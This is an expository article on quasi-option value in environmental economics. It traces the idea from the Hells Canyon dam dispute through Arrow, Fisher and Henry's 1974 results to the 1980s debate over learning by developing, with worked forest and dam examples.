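# Quasi-option value and irreversibility, from environmental economics to AI deployment

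## Dams, wilderness and the value of keeping options before 1974

In environmental economics, quasi-option value is the value of what a decision-maker can expect to learn before a later choice, given that nobody takes an irreversible step in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the term in 1974, and Claude Henry separately reached much the same result that year. The idea later merged with the theory of business investment, and since 2023 economists have built related models of when to adopt artificial intelligence. Its origin was the question of whether to dam a wild American river valley when nobody knew what the valley would be worth in fifty years.

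Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, became the test case. It is the deepest gorge in North America, and its narrow walls and heavy flow make it an exceptionally good place to generate electricity. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) recounts the dispute. In 1957 four private utilities proposed a dam at the High Mountain Sheep site. Two public bodies followed with rival plans, and in 1962 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, chose the utilities. The Interior Department, whose own plan had lost, sued. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the Commission to consider whether any dam there was in the public interest.

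### The net present value rule

Economists already had a method for judging dams called cost-benefit analysis, in which a single decision-maker (the planner) reduces an uncertain future to one figure. The planner calculates the expected value of benefits and costs by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The planner also discounts, or shrinks, future amounts, because money in hand today could earn a return elsewhere. At a discount rate of 9 percent, a dollar due next year is worth about 92 cents now, and a dollar due in fifty years little more than one cent. The net present value (NPV) is expected benefits minus expected costs, all discounted to today, and under the NPV rule the planner builds if it is above zero.

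Suppose a dam costs $100 million today and yields power worth $170 million next year. It also destroys a valley that will turn out to be worth either $10 million or $90 million to the public, with equal chances. The expected loss is $50 million, so the expected net benefit next year is $120 million, or about $110 million in today's money. The net present value is therefore about $10 million, so the planner builds. If the valley then proves to be worth $90 million, the dam has lost about $27 million, and the planner cannot undo the decision.

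An action is irreversible here if it removes options from every later choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) formally defines the extreme case as a position from which no later control can change where the system goes next. In milder cases, one choice preserves more options than another if it leaves the planner a larger set of possible actions afterwards, whatever happens. Leaving a valley undammed preserves more options than flooding it, because the planner can still build the dam next year but cannot turn a reservoir back into the old valley.

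In these models, the planner makes a decision, learns something new (from a visitor survey, a biological study or a new price for coal, for example), revises the probabilities, and decides again by the same standard. A planner who maximises expected payoff never does worse on average with a more informative source, a result that Graham-Tomasi takes from the theory of information. But new information is useful only if the planner can still act on it, so a survey that values the valley at $90 million doesn't help once the valley has been flooded.

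### Weisbrod's option demand and Krutilla's asymmetry

Burton Weisbrod was the first economist to name the value of keeping such a choice open. *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (Weisbrod 1964) examines goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and whose supply is costly or impossible to restart once it stops. Weisbrod's examples included national parks, hospitals and urban transit. A private owner would close a park whose entry fees did not cover its costs. Yet many people who have never visited the park might want to some day, and they would pay something now to be sure they could. The owner cannot charge them for this assurance, because each of them can enjoy it without paying. Weisbrod used the term "option demand" for this willingness to pay and argued that it could justify a subsidy.

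Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, later identified a flaw in the argument. Weisbrod assumed that the owner could charge each visitor the most that visitor would pay. A visitor charged that much gains nothing from the visit, so the option to make it has no value to them. Krashinsky kept the concept but attributed the market failure to free riding and the owner's inability to set such individual prices.

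John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, applied the idea to wilderness. In a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, he had evaluated dams on the Snake River by counting power, flood control and navigation, leaving the appeal of wild country out of the economic calculation. His 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" brought it in. Banzhaf explains that, for Krutilla, if people cared about a canyon, its loss was a cost of the dam like any other, even if they never went there and valued only its existence.

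Krutilla's more distinctive claim was that technological progress makes dam sites less valuable but cannot replace the wild places where dams might be built. A household gets the same use from a kilowatt-hour whether it comes from falling water, coal or a reactor, so any one dam site loses value as engineers improve the alternatives. Nobody can manufacture another Hells Canyon, however, so the value of existing places like it must rise when more people want to visit them or have more money to spend on them. Krutilla also noticed that preserving a place leaves development possible later, while developing it rules out preservation for good. Drawing on Weisbrod, he suggested that this gave preservation an option value even among people with no present use for the place.

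### The Hells Canyon study

In 1969 Krutilla testified before the Commission in the reopened case, and he and younger colleagues quantified the argument. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) presented the theoretical version in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. Their planner divides a fixed area between preserved and developed land to maximise the present value of the benefits from both, less the cost of investment. Investment cannot be negative, which makes development irreversible in the model.

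Irreversibility changes how much a planner should develop even when the future is perfectly known. If development could be undone, the planner would build until this year's marginal benefits equalled this year's marginal costs, and scale back when conditions changed. When it can't be undone, the planner should sometimes refuse a project that is justified on current figures, because they would soon want to remove it. Where the benefits of development fall steadily relative to those of preservation, as Fisher and colleagues believed they did in Hells Canyon, a project should be built immediately or not at all.

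They accepted that some changes to land can be reversed, since people had cleaned up and replanted some old coal mines and abandoned land sometimes returns to the wild by itself. But they thought neither kind of reversal had much bearing on an extinct species or a flooded canyon.

The companion paper, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, sets out the arithmetic more simply. Let b be the first year's benefit and i the discount rate, and add up over the years t:

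Present value of preservation = Σ b(1 + a)^t / (1 + i)^t

Present value of development = Σ b / [(1 + r)^t (1 + i)^t]

Here a is the yearly growth in the canyon's value to visitors, and r is the yearly rate at which technical progress erodes the dam's advantage. Growth effectively lowers the discount rate on the canyon's benefits, and erosion raises the rate on the dam's. With a at 5 percent and the discount rate i at 9 percent, the present value of the canyon's benefits falls by less than 4 percent a year.

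The dam's benefit was the saving over the cheapest alternative, a thermal power station. The cost of thermal power had been falling by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades, but conventional appraisals left out this trend because they held technology fixed at the date of construction. Correcting the error lowered the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent. But the dam and the thermal station were close in cost, so the net value of the site fell by about half, to $13.8 million in the central case.

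Valuing the canyon was harder, and Krutilla and Cicchetti turned the problem round. They asked how large the first year's preservation benefit would have to be for the canyon to match the dam. In their central case the number of visits people wanted to make grew by 10 percent a year until the canyon reached its capacity in year 20, after which growth slowed to the rate of the population by year 50. The amount people would pay for a given visit grew by 5 percent a year. On those assumptions each dollar of first-year benefit had a present value of $172.35. Dividing $13.8 million by that figure gives a threshold of $80,122. They then compared it with what they could count, using surveys by state game agencies and the US Forest Service:

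| Use of the canyon | Visitor days in first year | Value assigned per day | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing and other use of the stream | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Big-game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Hunting of upland birds | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Lost quality of the remaining hunting | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

The total of $895,000 is eleven times the threshold. A conventional appraisal would still have favored the dam, because the dam's annual benefit was $2.9 million.

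The growth rates matter more to the result than the values per day, which were judgments based on what people paid for private fishing and hunting rights. Those values would have to be far too high to change the result. Together, the growth rates make the canyon's benefits grow by about 15 percent a year for the first two decades, well above the discount rate. If the benefits never grew, each first-year dollar would have a present value of only about $11 at a 9 percent discount rate. The threshold would then be about $1.24 million, and building the dam would be the better choice. The published cases include some lower rates, and cutting the growth in willingness to pay from 5 to 4 percent raised the threshold from $80,122 to $115,008. The analysis also included a check that the implied price of a visit in the final year was not unreasonable. Relative to income, it was like a fee of about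 $10 at the time of the study. None of the published cases came near zero growth, however, so the conclusion rests on Krutilla's forecast that wild places would keep gaining value quickly.

It was also a forecast, with every growth rate fixed at the start. Fisher and colleagues noted that a planner who had left the canyon alone could change course later, for instance if energy costs began to rise again. They described such news as unanticipated, so the original plan could not account for it, and the freedom to respond to it added nothing to the calculated value of preservation. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had left out. They noted that preservation had come out ahead without it but that it might decide a closer case, and they ranked measuring it among the priorities for research.

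### Static option value and its sign

Economists were then debating Weisbrod's option value, which concerned risk. They usually measure a person's gain from a good as consumer surplus, the most the person would pay minus what they do pay. Someone with an even chance of wanting to visit the canyon, and a surplus of $100 from going, has an expected surplus of $50. The option price is the largest fixed payment that person would agree to today for guaranteed access, owed whether or not they ever want to visit. Static option value is the option price minus the expected surplus.

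In *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus* (1971), Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that this difference is never negative. If that had been right, every appraisal that used expected surplus would have undervalued wilderness. A year later, Richard Schmalensee found that the sign of the difference "depends on the details of individual preferences and circumstances".

Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the disagreement to two assumptions in a version of the argument that Cicchetti and Freeman had published with Krutilla and Clifford Russell. The first was that a person with access to the good is equally well off whether or not the person turns out to want it, as long as income is the same. The second, which they never stated, was that income is the same in both cases. If both assumptions hold, the option works as complete insurance,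 for which a risk-averse person pays extra.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Access to the canyon is worth $100 if the person wants to visit, and there is an even chance that they will. If their income is $200 either way, they will pay up to about $59 for guaranteed access, which is $9 more than the expected surplus of $50. If their income is $200 when they want to visit but only $50 when they don't, they will pay at most about $22, and option value is minus $28. Buying the option now increases the person's risk, because they must make the same payment even when their income is low but benefit only when it is high. Anderson thought that few real projects offered anything like complete insurance and that the earlier result, though correct on its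 assumptions, had limited practical use.

According to Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, Richard Bishop showed in 1982 that the sign of option value can be determined when people are sure they want the good and unsure only whether it will be available. Freeman replied in 1985 that Bishop had examined only one such case and that the sign was indeterminate in others. Graham-Tomasi considered the dispute of doubtful theoretical interest, because option price was already the right measure of what people gain or lose under uncertainty, given that nobody can arrange compensation after the event. Option value was only the difference between option price and expected surplus, a less suitable measure. Knowing the sign would still have been useful because expected surplus is easier to estimate. If option value were always positive, it would be safe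 to accept a preservation scheme that passed on expected surplus alone.

Whether positive or negative, this was a premium for bearing risk, and Romano (1994), in *Option and Quasi-Option Values*, points out that its derivation is timeless, because the person agrees to a payment once and cannot reconsider it when new information arrives. The Hells Canyon model let the planner act at many dates but included no new information at any of them. Analysts usually replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected values, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledges doing the same. If a valley is equally likely to prove worth $10 million or $90 million, the analyst writes down $50 million and recommends the dam, even if a survey already under way would reveal which value is correct. Krutilla had recognized in 1967 that the decision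 to build, unlike the decision to preserve, could not be reversed, but nobody had yet worked out the value of waiting for information such as the survey's results.

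## The 1974 results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Three papers from 1974 supplied the missing calculation. Kenneth Arrow, who had shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, wrote one with Anthony Fisher, who had worked with Krutilla on Hells Canyon. Claude Henry, an economist at the École Polytechnique in Paris, wrote the other two.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with a complaint from the economist Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and found that they treated a matter of probability as certain. Arrow and Fisher concluded that in some important cases uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits and justifies restricting it. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, names Krutilla's 1967 article as their immediate inspiration.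 He also lists precursors, including a 1962 paper by Marschak and Nelson, and thinks Arrow and Fisher's version stood out for its simplicity.

### The two-period model

A planner controls a forest for two periods. In the first, the planner either develops it, say as a mine, or preserves it. Before the second period, the planner learns what the developed land will be worth from then on. The planner can then choose again between developing and preserving the forest if it is still standing, but land that has already been developed stays developed regardless of what the planner has learned.

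It is simplest to measure every benefit relative to leaving the forest standing for good, so that never developing is worth zero. Let b be the net benefit of development in the first period. Let X be its net benefit in the second period, discounted to today. X is uncertain at the start, and it is the same whether the planner developed early or late. With E for the expected value and max for the larger of two numbers, the values of the planner's three possible positions are:

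A = b + E[X]

W_0 = max(0, E[X])

W_L = E[max(0, X)]

A is the value of developing now, when the planner collects b and then whatever X turns out to be. W_0 is the value of waiting when no news will come, so the planner must base the later choice on the average of X. W_L is the value of waiting when the planner will see X before choosing, and so will develop if X is positive and keep the forest if it is negative. The planner computes W_0 by averaging X and then choosing whether to develop, and W_L by making that choice for each value of X and then averaging the results.

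Suppose that developing the forest earns $10 million in the first period. Later, it is equally likely to earn $100 million because the mine proves rich or to lose $80 million because the forest had been protecting the towns downstream from floods.

| Plan | First period | Later, good case | Later, bad case | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now (A) | 10 | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Wait, no news (W_0) | 0 | 100 | −80 | 10 |
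| Wait, with news (W_L) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The net present value of developing now is 20, so a planner following the NPV rule would open the mine. But a planner who waits for the news can expect 50. Waiting gives up the 10 that the mine would have yielded in the first period, but it avoids an even chance of losing 80, an expected gain of 40. That 40 is the quasi-option value, W_L minus W_0.

The same result holds for the dam in the earlier example. The net present value of building it at once was about $10 million. Suppose the planner can build the same dam on the same terms a year later, when the survey has revealed what the valley is worth. The planner will then build only if the valley is worth $10 million rather than $90 million. This gives an even chance of gaining about $47 million a year from now, which is worth about $21 million today. Waiting a year without a survey would cost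 less than $1 million, leaving the planner with about $9 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between $21 million and $9 million, or about $12 million.

### Why quasi-option value is never negative

For every value of X, the larger of X and zero is at least X and at least zero. Averaging over the possible values of X preserves both inequalities, so W_L is at least E[X] and at least zero. W_L is therefore at least the larger of E[X] and zero, which is W_0.

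Fisher gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards. The average height of several points on such a curve is never less than the curve's height at their average horizontal position. The payoff of a planner who can still choose has this shape, because it is zero when X is negative and equals X when X is positive. In the forest example, the payoffs at the two possible values of X are 100 and 0, which average 50, while the average value of X is 10 and gives a payoff of only 10. Intuitively, a planner who receives news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

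Quasi-option value is zero if no possible news would change the later choice. If the mine's bad outcome were a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 80, the planner would develop in either case, and W_L and W_0 would both be 60. The future would still be uncertain, but the planner would have no reason to wait for more information. There is also no reason to wait if the uncertainty can never be resolved, as the OECD notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. It adds that the size of the gain from delay in other cases is an empirical question.

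Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, calculate quasi-option value exactly for a case with two outcomes. If later development looks worthwhile on average, quasi-option value is the probability of the bad outcome times the loss it would bring. Otherwise, it is the probability of the good outcome times the gain. In the forest example, increasing the possible loss from 80 to 100 would raise quasi-option value from 40 to 50. Losses above 100 would raise it no further, because a planner without news would then leave the forest alone in the second period, and only good news would change that decision.

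Unlike static option value, quasi-option value does not depend on the planner disliking risk. Fisher makes this clear by measuring benefits in money rather than satisfaction.

This independence from risk aversion mattered for public projects. In 1970 Arrow and Robert Lind had argued that a government could often disregard risk, because a loss shared among millions of taxpayers costs each of them very little. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, derives a similar result but finds that it fails for an uncrowded wilderness that everyone enjoys at once. Each person then bears the whole loss, and the total cost of risk grows with the population. Economists could therefore disagree about whether risk justifies government caution about wilderness, but the case for waiting in the forest example doesn't depend on the answer, since a planner who is indifferent to risk still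 expects 50 from waiting and 20 from developing.

The proof requires that whoever receives the news also makes the second choice, and makes it by the planner's standard. If someone else took over in the second period and opened the mine regardless, waiting would be worth 10 instead of 50, and the planner would do better to develop at once. The news may be about other people's values. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, imagine an authority that protects a lake and then learns that future generations will place a low value on it. The authority can allow pollution again, but if it had ruined the lake and then learned that they would value it highly, it could not undo the damage. In both cases the authority learns what later generations value but still makes the decision itself.

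### When developing now is still right

Suppose the mine yields 45 in the first period instead of 10. A rises to 55, but W_0 and W_L stay at 10 and 50 because a planner who waits gets nothing in the first period. Quasi-option value is therefore still 40, but developing now is worth 5 more than waiting. With these later payoffs, the planner should develop now if the first-period yield is above 40.

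It would be a mistake to approve the mine as soon as its net present value exceeded the quasi-option value. With a first-period yield of 35, the net present value is 45, which is more than 40, but waiting is still worth 50. The comparison leaves out something that waiting offers even without news, which is the chance to develop later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this the simple option value (SOV). It is W_0 minus the value of never developing, which here is 10. Traeger's rule is to act now only if

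NPV > QOV + SOV

In the forest example, the right-hand side is 40. A yield of 35 falls short of it by 5, and a yield of 45 exceeds it by 5. The net present value rule compares acting now with never acting. The right comparison is between acting now and waiting, so an analyst who starts from the rule has to add both corrections.

Mäler shows that a planner who overlooks the prospect of news can err only by developing too soon. If such a planner chooses to preserve the forest, A is below W_0 and therefore below W_L, so preserving is right. If developing is right even with news coming, A is above W_L and therefore above W_0, so the planner will develop. The planner errs only when A lies between W_0 and W_L, by developing when it would be better to preserve the forest and wait for the news.

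Some later definitions blur the difference between the value of learning and the gain from a better decision. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes a 2006 definition of quasi-option value as the net benefit of the best decision minus that of a decision that ignores the gains from delay and learning. In the forest example, the best decision is to wait, which is worth 50, while a planner who ignores learning develops, which is worth 20. The difference is 30, but the value of learning is 40. With a first-period yield of 45, both decisions are to develop, so the difference is zero, although learning would be worth as much as before to a planner who waited. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what learning is worth if the planner waits, whether or not waiting is the best decision.

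### Arrow and Fisher's correction

The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model can develop any fraction of the land. They assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so if one hectare is worth developing, every hectare is. Fisher and Hanemann point out in their 1985 note that the best choice in each period is therefore to develop all of the land or none of it.

Dasgupta's version of the model shows how irreversibility raises the bar. Let B_0 be the immediate benefit from developing one unit of forest. In the second period development of that unit brings a loss, so that its benefit B_x is negative, with probability p. Otherwise it brings a gain. The discount rate is r. If the planner could undo development at no cost, the two periods would be separate problems, and it would make sense to develop now whenever B_0 was above zero. When the planner cannot undo it, every unit developed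 now is a unit that will stay developed in the bad case, and developing now pays only if

B_0 > −p B_x / (1 + r)

The right-hand side is positive because B_x is negative. Dasgupta calls it the option value of conserving the forest. With an even chance of losing 80 and no further discounting, it equals 40, the same threshold as before.

The comparison with reversible development also shows why learning alone is no reason to wait. If the planner could close the mine and restore the forest at no cost, developing now would be worth 60, the immediate 10 plus 50 from an even chance of 100. Waiting would be worth 50. The news would be worth 40 on either path, because it would let the planner avoid an even chance of losing 80, so it would not affect which path to take. Irreversibility makes the news worthless to a planner who has already developed. In their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann define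 the correction for irreversibility this way, as the value of information to a planner who has kept the choice open minus its value to one who has not. In the forest example, the correction is 40 minus zero, or 40.

There they assume, as Arrow and Fisher did, that the news comes with time or from separate research, whatever the planner does (independent learning). If the planner could learn the mine's value only by digging, that would be a reason to dig. Economists argued in the 1980s about how often that was the case.

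Arrow and Fisher presented quasi-option value as a correction for planners who keep using averages. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note describes it as a shadow tax on development, a charge that nobody pays but that the analyst includes in the calculation. A planner who ignores learning compares A with W_0, which are 20 and 10 in the forest example, and develops. To get the right decision, the analyst subtracts a charge of W_L minus W_0 from A, which makes the gap between the adjusted A and W_0 the same as the gap between the original A and W_L. In the forest, the charge is 40 and turns A into minus 20, which is 30 below W_0, just as the original A was 30 below W_L. If the first period's yield is 45, the same charge leaves 15, which is still more than 10, so the planner rightly develops.

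The tax is more useful for explaining the error than as a shortcut for avoiding it. To set the tax, an analyst has to list the possible news, work out the best response to each piece and average the results. Those steps already give W_L, which the analyst can simply compare with A. Fisher and Hanemann accept that quasi-option value is a product of a proper decision analysis, not an input to one. It does not belong on a list of benefits beside, say, the value people place on the forest's existence. An analyst who had already allowed for learning would count quasi-option value twice by adding it as a benefit of preservation.

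In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher cautioned that an action's being irreversible does not by itself rule it out. Irreversibility reduces the benefits, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". In their abstract, they call for "some restriction of the activity" rather than a ban. The formulas for A, W_0 and W_L are not specific to forests, and according to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures*, Arrow and Fisher also noted that the idea may apply outside environmental economics, since uncertainty, information and irreversibility affect many kinds of decisions.

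### Henry's irreversibility effect

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, starts from the case of a ring highway around Paris, which planners could route through public forests or around them. The case was typical of his work at the time. *Man of Merit*, Linnemer's (2026) study of Henry's life, describes how he published theory in the 1970s while also making detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

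Henry proved that the usual practice of replacing random quantities with their expected values leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even when the planner is indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect. A planner in the forest example makes the same one-sided error by comparing A with W_0. Later writers use the name for the more general claim that the prospect of learning should reduce irreversible action today.

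Arrow and Fisher's planner learns the true state of the world before the second period. Henry worked with information structures, which can describe anything from no news to complete news, including news that is incomplete or unreliable. An information structure lists the signals a planner might receive and the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. After receiving a signal, the planner revises the probabilities of the states by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to states in which that signal was more likely.

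The forest example can illustrate a case between them. Suppose a geological and flood survey will report either "good" or "bad" before the second period, and is correct 80 percent of the time whether the outcome is good or bad. After a good report, the chance of the good outcome is 80 percent and developing is worth 64 on average. After a bad report, developing is worth minus 44 on average, so the planner keeps the forest. The two reports are equally likely, so waiting for the survey is worth 32. That is less than the 50 from perfect news but more than the 20 from developing now.

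If the survey is right 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 14, so the planner should develop at once. Waiting and developing at once are equally good when the survey is right two-thirds of the time. If it is right less than about 56 percent of the time, it has no quasi-option value, because development would look worthwhile on average even after a bad report, and the report would never change the planner's decision. How much a planner should give up to wait therefore depends on how accurate the information will be, and expecting to know more later is not enough to justify waiting.

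Information structures also make it possible to compare more information with less, not only some with none. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, state Henry's result as the claim that someone who expects more information before a future choice will take a less irreversible position today. When the choice is all or nothing, as with a road that either cuts through the forest or does not, better information raises W_L or leaves it unchanged. It has no effect on A, because a planner who has already built cannot use it. Better information can therefore change a decision to build into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Henry's result depends on the choice being all or nothing, much as Arrow and Fisher's depends on benefits being proportional to area. Economists later found that the effect can fail when the planner chooses how much to build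 and benefits do not rise in proportion.

Rauchs and Willinger tested whether people behave this way. Their subjects made a portfolio decision and later an investment decision, and the experimenters varied how much information the subjects could expect in between. Their choices strongly supported Henry's prediction. This is evidence about how people decide in a laboratory, where they know what information is coming and make both choices themselves.

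In his other 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, Henry called the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher had added "quasi" to separate their concept from the older premium for risk. Fisher and Hanemann treat the two names as labels for one idea, and Fisher later dropped the prefix as the older concept lost ground. Much of the literature after 1974 therefore uses "option value" for what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, and readers have to tell from context which concept an author means.

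### Whether anything is irreversible

The proofs assume irreversibility, but many economists at the time doubted that it existed. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalls two objections to the work he and Krutilla published in the early and mid 1970s. Some colleagues said that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others, probably the majority, said that nothing is irreversible, because people with enough skill and money can repair any damage or find a substitute for what they have lost.

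Fisher answered the majority with one argument about physical damage and another about what people value. When an operator drains a reservoir, its waterlogged banks may slide as the level falls, and if a muddy river fed the reservoir, sediment will have buried the old valley floor. Some visitors also value a canyon because it is authentic, as others value an original painting, and for them even a perfect reconstruction would be no substitute.

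Fisher also considered the objection that the alternative to a dam was often a power station that burned fuel. He agreed that burning fuel was irreversible too, but thought it mattered less because, as Krutilla had pointed out, fuel has good substitutes and a canyon may have none.

The argument for waiting still holds even if the majority's reply is partly right. Suppose the planner can restore the forest after bad news at a cost of 30. Developing now is then worth 45, made up of the immediate 10, an even chance of gaining 100 and an even chance of paying 30. Waiting is still worth 50. The planner should develop at once only if fully restoring the forest will cost less than 20, a quarter of the loss that restoration would prevent.

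## The 1980s dispute over how information arrives

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner learns more about the forest before the second period whether or not anyone has cut down a tree. Ten years later, economists considered the opposite case, in which nobody learns anything until the cutting starts. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently concluded that the planner should then develop at least some of the land. Freeman also argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives without development. Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann replied to both arguments in a paper written in 1985 and published in 1987.

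### A negative quasi-option value

According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman got negative quasi-option values because he subtracted the value of developing now (A) from the value of waiting with news (W_L). That difference is the net benefit of preservation, which can be positive or negative. In the forest example, it is 30 if the mine yields 10 in the first period and minus 5 if the mine yields 45. Quasi-option value is W_L minus W_0, which is 40 in both cases.

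The planner can decide whether to wait by looking at the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value is only the correction needed when a planner estimates that benefit without accounting for information that will arrive later. This part of the dispute was about a definition, and Fisher and Hanemann were right.

### Learning by developing

The other, stronger objection was that a planner might learn what clearing the forest does only by clearing it. A planner who waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth 10 instead of 50, less than the 20 from developing at once. Fisher and Hanemann conceded the point, which they said "surely requires no algebra". They called this dependent learning; Arrow and Fisher had proved their results for independent learning.

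Fisher had already met an earlier version of the argument, that development can be worthwhile as a way to find out whether the damage is irreversible. For example, a planner who clears and replants one corner of a forest learns whether the trees grow back. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, discuss a 1982 study by Miller and Lad and a related 1976 result by Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Joshua Gans later built a model of AI adoption around a similar possibility, that some harms are discovered only through use.

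Fisher and his co-authors defended the original result by asking what the planner is usually uncertain about. If the benefits of development are uncertain, the planner may have to develop to learn about them. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities. But economists had mostly applied quasi-option value to decisions in which the environmental costs or the benefits of preservation were uncertain. People usually resolve such uncertainty through research, such as testing whether native plants have medicinal properties. A proposal to develop a tract may prompt someone to pay for this research, but the knowledge still comes from the research.

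Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, add the case of a wild relative of corn that grows high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Unlike domesticated corn, it is perennial, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers the cost of reseeding every year. It is also immune to several major corn viruses. Botanists found it through a deliberate search, but they could not have done so if someone had already planted the area with a modern high-yield hybrid. Development destroys the evidence in cases like this, and Graham-Tomasi notes that the argument for waiting is stronger when conservation increases learning. He also accepts that oil exploration in a wilderness undermines that argument.

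These examples show that independent learning is common in conservation, but not how common it is, which Fisher and Hanemann called an empirical question. A single project can also involve both kinds of learning. In the forest example, the planner doesn't know whether the ore is rich or whether the trees protect the towns downstream from floods. Hydrologists could study the floods from rainfall and river records while the forest stands, but somebody has to drill to learn about the ore.

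### A pilot project in the forest

Drilling a few holes is not the same as opening a mine, however, and Fisher and Hanemann's other question was how much development the planner needs to do in order to learn. Suppose the planner can clear a share e of the forest in the first period, and that clearing this share reveals the truth about the whole. The planner earns 10e at once. If the news is good, the planner clears the rest and earns 100. If it is bad, the planner stops and loses only 80e. The expected value is

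10e + ½(100) − ½(80e) = 50 − 30e

A pilot project that clears 10 percent of the forest is therefore worth 47, compared with 10 for waiting without news and 20 for clearing everything. The pilot is worth 3 less than free news that arrives by itself, because it earns 1 in the first period but brings an even chance of losing 8. It is still worth more than the 32 from waiting for the flood and geological survey that was right 80 percent of the time.

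Freeman was right, as were Miller and Lad, that this planner should not leave the whole forest standing. But under the NPV rule the planner would clear all of it, while the pilot leaves 90 percent standing. Dependent learning favours development over waiting, and in this example it also favours a small development over a large one. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, report that Miller and Lad attributed option value to the flexibility of deciding in steps. A pilot gives up very little of that flexibility.

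Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano explain that the planner should then develop either as little or as much as possible. In the forest example, clearing more than the minimum adds first-period yield but brings an expected loss of 40, with both measured per whole forest. The planner should therefore clear as little as possible if the yield is 10 and everything if it is 45.

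Fisher and Hanemann also defined a quasi-option value for the smallest feasible development. The 10 percent pilot is worth 47 and would be worth 11 if it revealed nothing, so its quasi-option value is 36. This value is never negative, again because a planner can always ignore the news. In the abstract of the published reply, Fisher and Hanemann call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust". That is true of the sign, but the 36 is a reason to run a pilot, not to leave the forest alone.

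### How much development it takes to learn

Small pilots are not always so informative. Attanasi and Montesano point out that the deeper a company drills, the more likely it is to find out whether there is oil, and that felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. They therefore make the chance of learning rise with the amount of development. If p is the chance that clearing a share e reveals the truth, the plan in the forest example is worth

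10 + 10e + 40p(1 − e)

The first 10 is what the forest is worth later to a planner without news. The next term is the first-period yield. The last is the value of the news, which is 40 for an intact forest but applies only to the part still standing. The result depends on how quickly p rises with e:

| How clearing reveals the truth | Value of a 10% pilot | Best share to clear first | Value of clearing that share |
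|---|---|---|---|
| Any clearing reveals it | 47 | As little as possible | Just under 50 |
| The chance is the square root of the share cleared | 22.4 | 44% | 29.3 |
| The chance equals the share cleared | 14.6 | 62.5% | 25.6 |
| Only clearing everything reveals it | 11 | 100% | 20 |

If only full development is informative, the planner should develop the whole forest, because doing so has a positive NPV and no other plan offers any useful information. The information from full development comes too late to affect any decision. In the two middle cases, the planner has to clear a large part of the forest to have a good chance of learning about the rest. A 10 percent pilot is better than clearing everything only if it has more than a one in four chance of revealing the truth.

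Fisher and Hanemann reached the same conclusion in general terms. The policy implications of dependent learning depend on what they called the information production function, especially how fast its returns diminish. A planner who learns nearly everything from the first few hectares should start small. But if each hectare yields as much information as the one before, starting small may be worse than not experimenting at all.

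Most real planners can learn in both ways, and Attanasi and Montesano's main contribution is to combine them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that news will arrive by itself. Waiting is then worth 18, so a planner choosing between waiting and clearing everything should clear everything. Now suppose that clearing also raises the chance of learning, by up to 20 percentage points if the whole forest is cleared. The best plan is to clear 62.5 percent first, which is worth about 21. Because the planner can learn from development, more than a third of the forest is left standing, at least until the second period.

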